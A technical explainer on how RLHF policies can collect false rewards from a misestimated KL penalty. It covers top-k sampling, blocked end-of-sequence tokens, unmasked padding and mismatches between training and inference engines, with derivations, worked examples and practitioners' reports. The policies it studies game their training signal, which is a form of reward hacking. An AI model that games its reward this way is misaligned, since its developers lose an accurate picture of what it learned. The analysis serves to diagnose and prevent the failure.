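# How RLHF policies exploit the KL penalty and other regularisation terms

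## What is the penalty in RLHF, and what would it mean to exploit it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. In RL terms, this probability distribution is the model's policy, written π. An RL algorithm draws responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions of RLHF also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. Code computes this penalty from samples, and a policy can sometimes raise its total score through the penalty without doing the task any better.

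*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual three-stage pipeline in full. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref. Second, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train another network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. This score is the task reward. Third, in the RL stage, the policy starts from the fine-tuned model and learns to increase the task reward minus the penalty. Two algorithms dominate this stage. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a "critic" network to predict future reward, while GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt.

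Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) introduced the penalty to RLHF in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, taking it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. Without a penalty, the policy produced continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, because the reward model was trained only on text that resembles the reference policy's and its scores mean little far from there. Ziegler and colleagues gave two further reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the output varied. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since labellers judged only style. Stiennon,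 Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the penalty for summaries of Reddit posts, both to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are meaningful and to keep its output varied.

Another argument for the penalty is that pure reward maximisation puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

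### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x and a response y, the RL stage maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the task reward, the average runs over responses drawn from π, and the coefficient β sets the price of drift. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, again over text drawn from π:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

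The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy have the same distribution, and it grows when the policy puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any policy that can produce it, so the penalty rules that response out, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

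The best policy for this objective has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. Fix the prompt and maximise over the probabilities π(y), subject to their summing to one. With λ as the multiplier for that constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

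π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose there are only two responses, a common one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives the rare response probability 0.45. At β = 0.1 it gives it more than 0.999.

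The objective can also take another form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives up to constants:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_opt)

The return for each prompt therefore cannot exceed β · log Z(x). In the example with β = 0.5, this limit is about 0.25, well below the available reward of 1, because moving towards the rare response increases the KL penalty.

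### How code computes the penalty

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over whole responses exactly. The GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues come in about 10^113 varieties. Practical algorithms therefore estimate it from the responses that the policy happens to produce, as Whitammer, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

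log-ratio of a token = log π(token) − log π_ref(token)

each probability being conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. This is the simplest estimator of the KL divergence, known as K1. In PPO-style RLHF every token receives −β times its log-ratio as a reward, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response. The code works these numbers out once, when it samples the response, and then holds them fixed during the update.

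Take a response of three tokens, the last of them the EOS token, with which a model ends its response, and let β be 0.1:

| Token | π | π_ref | Log-ratio | Reward from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 | −0.069 |
| rained | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 | +0.092 |
| EOS | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.41 | −0.041 |
| Whole response | | | +0.18 | −0.018 |

The middle token receives a positive reward from the penalty, and this is not an error. The policy gives "rained" a lower probability than the reference policy does, so the log-ratio is negative whenever it draws that word. If the only alternative at that point is "snowed", to which the policy gives 0.8 and the reference policy 0.5, the log-ratio for "snowed" is +0.47. The policy draws "rained" a fifth of the time and "snowed" the rest, so the average log-ratio is 0.2 × (−0.92) + 0.8 × 0.47, or about +0.19, which means the term still penalises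 the policy on average.

### Why an exact penalty cannot pay the policy

That result does not depend on the numbers chosen. For any positive u, log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Put u = π_ref(y)/π(y) and average over responses drawn from π:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π_ref/π)] ≤ E[π_ref/π − 1]

E[π_ref/π − 1] = (total π_ref of the responses π can produce) − 1 ≤ 0

The exact KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The penalty on a single response can still be negative, which raises the reward, and so can the average over a small batch by chance. But an exact penalty cannot raise the policy's reward on average.

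In the simplest case, the task reward is zero and the objective is just −β · KL(π‖π_ref). Its maximum is zero, reached when π = π_ref. If such a run settles at an average return clearly above zero, the excess must come from an error in the KL estimate.

### Three ways the penalty can fail

A policy can exploit the penalty without any intent. The update raises the probability of tokens that came with a better-than-expected return. When the penalty is part of the reward, the return combines it with the task reward in a single number, so a gain from either source has the same effect on the policy. People use "exploit" for at least three different failures, with different causes and remedies.

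A *false bonus* is positive return that the policy receives because the estimated KL is negative on average. The proof above assumes that the samples come from the same π whose probabilities enter the log-ratio. Suppose the sampling code in the example drew "rained" half the time, although the policy gives it a probability of one fifth. The average log-ratio at that token would then be about −0.22, and subtracting this negative penalty would increase the reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, its open-source library for RL on language models, warns that a policy that learns to push the estimate below zero is rewarded for it.

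The penalty can have a *wrong gradient* even when the KL estimate is right on average. Training follows the derivative of the objective, and a good estimate of a quantity may not have a good derivative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to use the KL estimate. The code can treat it as a fixed number that weights the update (the penalty in the reward), or differentiate it directly (the penalty in the loss). PPO-style RLHF does the former, while the original GRPO has a separate KL term in its objective. If the code differentiates K1 directly, on tokens freshly sampled from the policy, the gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. (The alternative estimators K2 and K3 behave differently.) The logged KL is then correct, but the penalty doesn't restrain the policy. This error doesn't reward the policy for drifting, but lets it drift as though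 β were zero.

*Bad behaviour with a small penalty* can occur even when the code has no errors. KL divergence measures how far probabilities have moved, not whether the change was good. If the reference policy does something harmful in one response out of a hundred, a policy that does it every time, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment policy a KL divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens.

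They also ran into a case of this by accident. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The text stayed fluent throughout, as the penalty was meant to ensure.

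### How this differs from exploiting the reward model

The better-known problem in RLHF is over-optimisation of the reward model, where the policy increases r by finding responses that score well but that people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model with different values of β, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This can happen even when the penalty correctly measures the policy's drift, because the reward model can overvalue the resulting responses by more than the penalty subtracts.

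A better penalty does only a limited amount to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a policy trained against an imperfect proxy while a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. At a given KL distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the run early, though this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a policy confined to a smaller region around the reference still maximises the wrong reward within that region.

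Exploiting the penalty is clearly distinct from exploiting the reward model when the policy collects a false bonus, which can appear with a perfect reward model or with no task reward at all. The distinction is less clear when bad behaviour incurs only a small penalty. The behaviour must still earn enough reward to outweigh that penalty, often because of an error in r (in the accident above, a reversed sign). The two problems then occur together, but it still helps to ask separately why the behaviour scored well and why the penalty was so small.

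### RLHF and RLVR in 2026

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and there is no reward model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose RLVR because every prompt in their training data allowed such a check, so they could avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate the gradient. Checking answers with a program removes much of the original reason for the penalty, since a correct answer stays correct however far the policy has moved. But with β = 0 the objective makes no reference to the starting model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had, as the danger.

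Practice has split roughly along these lines. Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, while many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have none. His companion lecture, *Lecture 10*, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained without one. Some recipes for reasoning models do keep the penalty. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001, as does one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe. In that stage, the policy learns to search the web and another language model grades its answers. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, drifted from 0.72 to 1.12. With the penalty, it stopped rising at 0.94. These recipes are all published, and closed laboratories may do something else.

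When the KL penalty is part of the reward, it adds up over tokens, so even a coefficient of 0.001 can matter in the long responses that reasoning models write. At β = 0.001, an average log-ratio of −0.1 over 10,000 tokens adds 1 to the reward, the same as a correct answer under a checker that awards one point.

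## How can a policy be paid by a negative KL estimate?

Hugging Face's FAQ for its TRL library attributes the false bonus from a negative KL estimate to the way the library generates text. Sampling directly from the policy avoids the problem, but the library's generation function may drop unlikely tokens, block some tokens or insert others, depending on its settings. The FAQ warns that exploiting the resulting mismatch with the policy can be much easier than learning the task, and that the bonus can be far larger than the task reward.

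The gap exists because generation and scoring are separate steps. First the sampling code produces the tokens. Then both models process the finished text, and the code looks up the probability each model gives to each token. The penalty treats a token the same way whether it was drawn from the policy's full distribution, drawn from a shortlist or inserted by the code.

### The average log-ratio when another distribution supplies the tokens

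Let q be the distribution that actually supplies the tokens. The average of K1, the plain log-ratio, is then

E_q[log(π/π_ref)] = E_q[log(q/π_ref)] − E_q[log(q/π)] = KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π)

The first step only adds and subtracts log q. If q = π, the second term vanishes and leaves the true KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Otherwise, the average is negative whenever q is closer to the reference policy than to the policy in training. In the earlier example with "rained" and "snowed", the faulty code drew "rained" half the time, exactly as often as the reference policy would, so KL(q‖π_ref) was zero. KL(q‖π) was 0.22, so the average log-ratio was −0.22.

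For a fixed q, the average has no lower bound. If q produces a certain token half the time, each tenfold cut in the policy's probability for that token lowers the average by about 1.15 nats, and that probability can get arbitrarily close to zero.

In practice q usually depends on the policy, because the sampling code starts from the policy's probabilities and then edits them. Many of these edits have the same form. The code allows a set A of tokens, discards the rest, and rescales the probabilities inside A so that they sum to one. Let π(A) and π_ref(A) be the total probability that each model gives to the allowed tokens before any rescaling. For an allowed token a, π(a) = q(a) · π(A). Likewise π_ref(a) = q_ref(a) · π_ref(A), where q_ref is the reference policy rescaled in the same way. Substituting both into the log-ratio gives

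E_q[log(π/π_ref)] = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) + KL(q‖q_ref)

The last term measures how differently the two models distribute probability among the allowed tokens, and it is never negative. A negative average must therefore come from the first term, which is negative when the policy gives the allowed tokens less total probability than the reference policy does. The policy thus increases its reward by moving probability onto tokens that the sampling code excludes. Those tokens would have large positive log-ratios, but they are never sampled, so they don't enter the average.

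### Top-k sampling

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. The FAQ describes a policy that flattens its distribution, so that the top k tokens become less likely than under the reference policy but still get selected.

In an example with k = 2, the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the policy gives them 0.06 and 0.03. Both models spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

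| Tokens | π_ref | π | Log-ratio | Share of draws, top-2 | Share of draws, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.06 | −2.30 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.03 | −2.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.91 | +2.21 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Average log-ratio | | | | −2.30 | +1.80 |

With GPT-2's vocabulary, each of the other tokens has a probability of about 0.00002 under the policy, so the first two tokens remain the top two. After rescaling, their probabilities are two thirds and one third, the same as under the reference policy, so the sampled text and the task reward don't change. But each sampled token has a log-ratio of −2.30. Over 50 such tokens at β = 0.1, the penalty adds 11.5 to the return, whereas an exact penalty would have subtracted 9.0.

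Under plain sampling, this policy would write gibberish, because roughly nine tokens in ten would come at random from the whole vocabulary. Developers who evaluate the model with the same top-k setting that creates the bonus would not see the gibberish.

The bonus from top-k sampling is limited because the favoured tokens must remain the k most likely. In this example, the policy can flatten its distribution until the second token is barely more likely than each of the others, which gives an average log-ratio of about −9.6. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is top-k sampling with k = 1, and the policy can exploit it in the same way.

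Top-p (nucleus) sampling has a much tighter limit. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p, so π(A) is at least p and the average log-ratio cannot fall below log p. For p = 0.9, that is −0.105 per token. Over 50 tokens at β = 0.1, the bonus is at most about 0.5, though it can add up over a very long response.

Truncated sampling can be a deliberate choice. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, recommends top-p and top-k sampling in RL because they keep extremely unlikely tokens out of the training data. It also warns that truncation destabilises training by making the sampling policy and the trained policy differ in which tokens they can produce. DeepSeek's code therefore applies the same truncation to both. The same mismatch causes the false bonus, though the report is concerned with its effect on the policy update.

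### Minimum length

Developers sometimes set a minimum length to prevent empty or one-word responses. Until the response reaches that length, the sampling code sets the probability of the EOS token to zero and rescales the others. The allowed set A is then every token except EOS.

Suppose that at a blocked step the policy gives EOS a probability of 0.99 and the reference policy gives it 0.05, while the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Then π(A) = 0.01 and π_ref(A) = 0.95. Whichever token the code draws, its log-ratio is

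ln(0.01/0.95) = −4.55

Twenty blocked steps at β = 0.1 add 9.1 to the return. Once the block lifts, the policy will almost certainly produce EOS, with a log-ratio of +2.99, which subtracts 0.3 from the return. The text up to that point is what the reference policy would have written under the same block. Without the block, the policy would end its response at the first token 99% of the time, and the exact KL divergence at that step would be 2.91 nats.

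Here only numerical precision limits the bonus. If the policy raises the probability of EOS to 0.9999, the log-ratio falls to −9.16, and each further nine after the decimal point lowers it by another 2.30.

Two versions of the FAQ contradict each other on this case. In the version on Hugging Face's documentation site, the policy gives EOS a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. In the version a user quoted in the Hugging Face forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, EOS gets a very high probability and the other tokens very low ones. The user understood why a sampled estimate can be negative, but not why these settings would make it negative.

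The derivation above shows that the version in the forum thread is right. The average can be negative only if π(A) is smaller than π_ref(A), so the policy must give EOS more probability than the reference policy does. If the policy instead cuts the probability of EOS from 0.05 to almost zero, π(A) is nearly 1 and the first term is ln(1/0.95), or about +0.05. The other term can only add to this, so a policy that avoids EOS receives a small penalty at every blocked step. Someone who relied on the documentation site while debugging would look for a policy that has stopped ending its responses, but the policy that collects the bonus would end them immediately.

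### Padding after a finished response

Code usually generates responses in batches and stores them in a rectangular array, filling the rest of each shorter response's row with padding tokens. These tokens are not part of the response and should not count towards the penalty. The version of the FAQ in the forum thread warns that the policy can learn to give padding tokens very low probabilities if the code fails to mask or remove them. The version on the documentation site does not include this warning.

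In this case the allowed set has a single member, the padding token, and the formula reduces to

log-ratio = log(π(pad)/π_ref(pad))

If the reference policy gives the padding token a probability of one in a million and the policy gives it one in a billion, each padding token has a log-ratio of −6.91. At β = 0.1, a response followed by 40 padding tokens receives a bonus of 27.6, more than twice the bonus for 50 real tokens in the top-k example.

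The policy can also get this bonus with almost no change in its behaviour. The top-k and minimum-length bonuses require a policy that would behave terribly under plain sampling. Here the exact KL divergence at each padding position is about a millionth of a nat, and the text before the padding need not change. The bonus may still influence that text, though, because responses are padded to the length of the longest one in the batch, so a shorter response has more padding and gets a larger bonus.

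The FAQ recommends using the EOS token as padding for the many models that have no separate padding token. Code then cannot identify padding by the token alone, because the policy generates the first EOS and the rest are filler. NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* describes how another RL library handles this. The library stores the length of each sequence and records a log-probability of zero at every padding position. If it does this for both models, the log-ratio at those positions is zero and padding adds nothing to the KL estimate.

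All of these bonuses depend on K1. The estimators K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, and K3, which is r − 1 − log r with r = π_ref/π, cannot be negative for any token, whatever distribution the token was sampled from. For the top-k policy above, K2 gives 2.65 per token and K3 gives 6.70. Both overestimate the true value of 1.80, but neither gives the policy a bonus. Their other weaknesses concern their gradients.

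### When a separate engine generates the text

Even plain sampling can involve a mismatch, because large RL systems usually divide the work between two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates responses quickly, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the probabilities and updates the weights. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *QaRL* (2026) calls the two distributions the sampler policy and the learner policy.

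The identity also covers this case, with q as the inference engine's distribution and π as the training engine's. The average log-ratio is again KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π), but the second term is no longer zero. It lowers the average because of a selection effect. The inference engine gives some tokens slightly more probability than the training engine does, and those tokens appear more often in the samples. So on average, the training engine gives the sampled tokens a slightly lower log-probability than the inference engine did.

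*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the difference in log-probability between the training and inference engines while training Qwen3-1.7B. The average size of the difference was small in every batch, but for some tokens the difference came close to 1, making one engine's probability almost three times the other's. In a response by the larger Qwen3-8B, the engines differed on the most likely token after "The problem states". The inference engine continued with "that", where the training engine would have put a colon and started a new line.

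The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". A tiny rounding difference can switch a token to different experts, which then affects all later layers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-odds that the two engines gave to each sampled token. In a dense model, the differences clustered tightly around zero, as expected from rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also near zero, but a few were very large.

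The average log-ratio cannot fall below −KL(q‖π), which limits how much a policy could gain from this. For small differences in log-probability, KL(q‖π) is about half their mean square. If the engines' log-probabilities typically differ by 0.02, that is 0.0002 nats per token. If one token in a thousand also differs by a full nat, that adds roughly 0.0005. At β = 0.001, the bonus over 10,000 tokens is then at most about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The bonus could grow if training drove the two engines further apart, but an update would have to lower the training engine's probability for tokens that the inference engine continues to produce from the same weights. I would be more worried about an unintended top-k setting.

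Differences between the training and inference engines can seriously harm training even without any bonus from the KL penalty. To isolate their effect, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. In one comparison on a mixture-of-experts model, the run with vLLM improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached 0.753. The paper attributes the difference to weight updates that partly fit numerical quirks of the training engine, which do not carry over to the text that the inference engine produces. In a small test with Qwen3-1.7B, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one the update called for, while with VeXact none did. As with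 a false bonus, training improves a number in one engine without improving the other's behaviour, but here the error enters through the policy update rather than the KL penalty.

The same experiments show how little a K1 value near zero can reveal. In a GRPO run where the training engine recomputed the probabilities of the sampled tokens, K1 and K3 stayed close to their VeXact values for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. K1 even came out lower than with VeXact, because positive and negative values cancelled within each batch. (These estimates compared the policy with its own previous version and not with the reference policy, but the signs cancel in the same way.)

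Reusing old samples creates another mismatch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how RL systems typically generate one large batch and split it across several updates. After the first update, the tokens come from an older policy. PPO-style code avoids a false bonus by computing the penalty once, at sampling time, when the policy being scored is still the one that generated the text. Code that recomputes K1 after each update can produce a false bonus, with the older policy taking the place of q in the identity.

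### When a negative estimate is a symptom

A negative log-ratio on a single token or response is normal, as the "rained" example showed, and K1 could not be right on average without such values. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a paper on training models for lower-resource languages, however, calls the sampled estimate very rough and treats its occasional negative values as a flaw.

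Even the average over a batch can be negative by chance, especially early in training, when the policy has hardly moved. If the log-ratios of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true KL divergence is about 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 nats per token. The average over 1,600 independent tokens then has a standard error of 0.05/√1600, which is also 0.00125. About one such batch in six would therefore have a negative average even with correct code. An average that stays negative over many batches is harder to attribute to chance, because the chance errors should cancel.

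Large negative values are suspicious even when they occur only once. Under correct sampling, the average of π_ref/π is at most 1, as the proof that an exact penalty cannot pay the policy showed. A log-ratio of −c or lower means that π_ref/π is at least e^c, and an average of at most 1 leaves room for this only so often:

P(log-ratio ≤ −c) ≤ e^(−c)

This holds for whole responses as well as single tokens. A correctly sampled response has a log-ratio of −3 or lower at most 5% of the time, and −10 or lower less than once in 20,000 responses. The top-k policy above reaches −115 on every 50-token response.

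These checks depend on which KL the software reports. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists `objective/kl` separately from the KL divergence between consecutive versions of the policy, and warns that the two differ. The reward uses `objective/kl`.

### Reports from practitioners

The most informative account is an October 2020 comment by Leandro von Werra, TRL's original developer, preserved in *trl metrics*, an archive of the library's issue tracker. Von Werra had run into negative KL twice, both times because of the generation function. The policy had exploited padding tokens and the blocking of EOS before the minimum length. Von Werra attributed this to the policy giving "astronomically small" log-probabilities to tokens that the function set by hand. That agrees with the derivation for padding but has the direction wrong for a blocked EOS, where the policy gains by making EOS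 more likely. The FAQ on the documentation site makes the same mistake. Von Werra then wrote a simpler sampling function to replace the library's own. The comment includes no training logs.

Von Werra was replying to a user whose model was slowly diverging and producing garbage while its KL estimate was negative. The user later traced the negative values to greedy decoding and a misalignment in the sampling code. After the fix, the KL estimate was positive, between 1.5 and 16, but the quality of the sentences still declined, so the negative estimate was evidently not the only problem.

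A user reported a more extreme case in *Unstable PPO training*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum. The user was training a small Gemma model to answer questions from a given passage, with a separately trained relevance model providing the reward. TRL logged a KL of −5529.82 and a warning that this might be "a precursor for failed training", possibly because of wrong generation settings. By the bound above, a value this negative cannot be due to chance. Either the tokens did not come from the policy that the code scored, or there was an error in the arithmetic.

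Judging by other messages from the same run, a numerical breakdown is at least as plausible as a policy collecting a bonus. TRL skipped a batch because the average ratio between the updated policy's probabilities and those at sampling time was about 2.4 quadrillion, against a threshold of 10. An average that high means at least one token's log-probability rose by more than 35 nats. The run stopped soon afterwards with invalid numbers. The user tried other data types, an explicit EOS token and a minimum output length, though a minimum length can itself push the estimate below zero. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure, and the thread does not establish its cause.

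## Why might the penalty be easier to exploit than the task is to learn?

The claim that a policy can exploit a negative KL estimate more easily than it can learn the task comes from Hugging Face's FAQ, which cites no experiment. Leandro von Werra's account shows that the problem occurred in practice, but not how quickly the policy found the bonus from a negative estimate or how hard the task was, so the claim rests on experience. It is plausible because the penalty is applied at every token, depends only on probabilities the code has already computed, and can grow without limit. But these features help a policy only if the training update moves towards the bonus, which depends on where the code puts the penalty.

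### A signal at every token

In PPO-style RLHF, the reward model's score usually arrives with the last token, while every token has its own penalty term, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences for reasoning models by dividing a response into attempts at the problem and decisions to stop or try again. The penalty has hundreds of terms for an attempt but only one for a decision. The task reward weights both by the same number, the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected.

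A reward at every token makes it easier to tell which choices mattered. With one score for a 200-token response, the update raises or lowers the probabilities of all 200 tokens together, and only averaging over many responses separates the useful tokens from the rest.

On-policy distillation shows how quickly a policy can learn from a dense signal. A student model writes the responses, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores each token by log π_teacher − log π_student. This is equivalent to training on the KL penalty alone, with the teacher as the reference policy. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models trained this way matched RL-trained models on mathematics benchmarks with a tenth of the compute that GRPO used. Some of that speed must come from the teacher's knowledge, which a false bonus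 from the KL penalty lacks.

A dense penalty can also hold back learning from a sparse reward. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits in written steps, then used RL to extend it to eight digits. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", such as a comma where the model tended to close a bracket and drop a digit. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its initial level.

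Vassoyan and colleagues then weighted the penalty at each token by the original model's certainty, raised to the power 150. A token with certainty 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with certainty 0.87 keeps about a billionth. The policy learned markedly better with this weighting, which suggests that a penalty on a handful of tokens can determine whether a policy learns the task, at least in a small model on a simple problem. The experiment doesn't show that a tiny penalty coefficient can steer exploration, because the coefficient was 5.

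### One success in a thousand samples

The gap between the two signals is widest when the task is hard. Suppose success depends on a single choice that the policy gets right once in 1,000 samples. A batch of 512 responses then contains no success 60% of the time, and GRPO gets no task signal from a group of responses that all fail.

Even the exact derivative of the expected reward is small. A model gives each token a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If one logit controls the success probability p, the expected reward changes by p(1 − p) per unit of that logit, which is about 0.001 when p is about 0.001. An estimate from a single response has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it takes an average over about 1,000 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the derivative.

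The derivative is much larger in the earlier minimum-length example, where the sampling code blocks the EOS token for 20 steps. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy starts with the reference policy's EOS probability of 0.05. As derived below, the derivative of each step's bonus with respect to the EOS logit is β times the EOS probability, or 0.005. If the same logit controls all 20 steps, the total is 0.1, which is a hundred times the derivative for the task. If the two models also agree on the relative probabilities of the other tokens, the bonus has no sampling noise, because every permitted token has the same log-ratio.

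If training followed both derivatives exactly, with the same step size, the EOS probability would reach one half in about a hundredth of the updates it would take the success rate to get there. In real training, noise in the task's derivative would widen the gap.

This comparison depends heavily on the task. If the policy already succeeded half the time, the task's derivative would be 0.25, which is larger than the bonus's derivative at the start. A reward model also grades every response, so RLHF seldom has to wait for a rare success. The argument works best for difficult tasks with a pass-or-fail checker, where developers often leave out the KL penalty.

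The possible gains also differ in size. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy. On that scale, the bonus of 9.1 in the minimum-length example is about nine standard deviations. A checker that awards one point limits the task reward to one, but normalising a reward model doesn't cap its score.

A large bonus can also leave the task reward with little influence when code divides advantages by their standard deviation, as many implementations do. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 3 across responses, and a pass-or-fail task reward with one success in 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.03, the task contributes about 1% of the signal after the division.

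### Does the update follow the bonus?

A large bonus affects training only if the gradient points towards it. The blocked EOS token is a good test of this because the whole bonus depends on one probability.

Let e be the policy's EOS probability at a blocked step and e_ref the reference policy's. If the two models otherwise agree, as in the minimum-length example, the penalty adds this much to the return:

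bonus = β · ln((1 − e_ref)/(1 − e))

Raising the EOS logit z changes e at the rate e(1 − e). Therefore

d(bonus)/dz = β · e(1 − e)/(1 − e) = βe

This is always positive. A training method that followed the true derivative of the return would keep raising the EOS logit.

With the penalty in the reward, the code doesn't follow this derivative. It treats the bonus as a fixed number and uses it to weight the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. For any token other than EOS, raising the EOS logit lowers that log-probability at the rate e. The update therefore moves the EOS logit in proportion to

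bonus × (−e)

A positive bonus makes the sampled tokens more likely and EOS less likely, which shrinks the bonus. If e is below e_ref, the bonus is negative and the update raises e. So without a baseline, the penalty still pulls the EOS probability towards the reference policy's, even though the code never samples EOS.

Most RL code subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, to reduce noise. In PPO the critic provides this estimate. Here the bonus is the same whichever token the policy samples, so an accurate baseline cancels it, and the penalty doesn't push the EOS logit up or down.

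With K1 in the loss, the code differentiates the log-ratio itself and moves the policy to reduce it. This pushes down the log-probability of every sampled token, and the EOS logit moves by

−β × (−e) = βe

which is exactly the derivative of the bonus. The table shows the direction and size of each update for e_ref = 0.05 and β = 0.1, counting only the penalty at that step.

| EOS probability | Log-ratio of sampled token | Change in EOS logit: penalty in reward, no baseline | Penalty in reward, exact baseline | K1 in loss |
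|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.03 | +0.00006 | 0 | +0.002 |
| 0.50 | −0.64 | −0.032 | 0 | +0.050 |
| 0.99 | −4.55 | −0.451 | 0 | +0.099 |

K1 in the loss raises the EOS logit even in the first row, where there is no bonus yet. The reference policy's log-probability is constant, so it drops out of the derivative and cannot restrain the policy. As e approaches 1, the update approaches β rather than zero, so the EOS logit keeps rising and the bonus grows without limit.

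The same holds for any fixed distribution q that supplies the tokens. On average, K1 in the loss moves the policy in the direction

−β · E_q[∇ log π] = β · ∇KL(q‖π)

This pushes the policy away from q. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) splits the gradient of a KL estimate into two parts, one from the change in the estimate itself and one from the change in how likely each sample is. For K1, the first part is guaranteed to average to zero only if the samples come from the policy. In the blocked-EOS case, the first part is the one that drives the policy toward the bonus.

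The estimator matters as well as the placement. GRPO popularised using K3 in the loss, which pushes the EOS logit by −βe(π_ref/π − 1), where π_ref/π is the ratio for the sampled token. At e = 0.99 this push is about −9.3, which strongly opposes the drift towards EOS.

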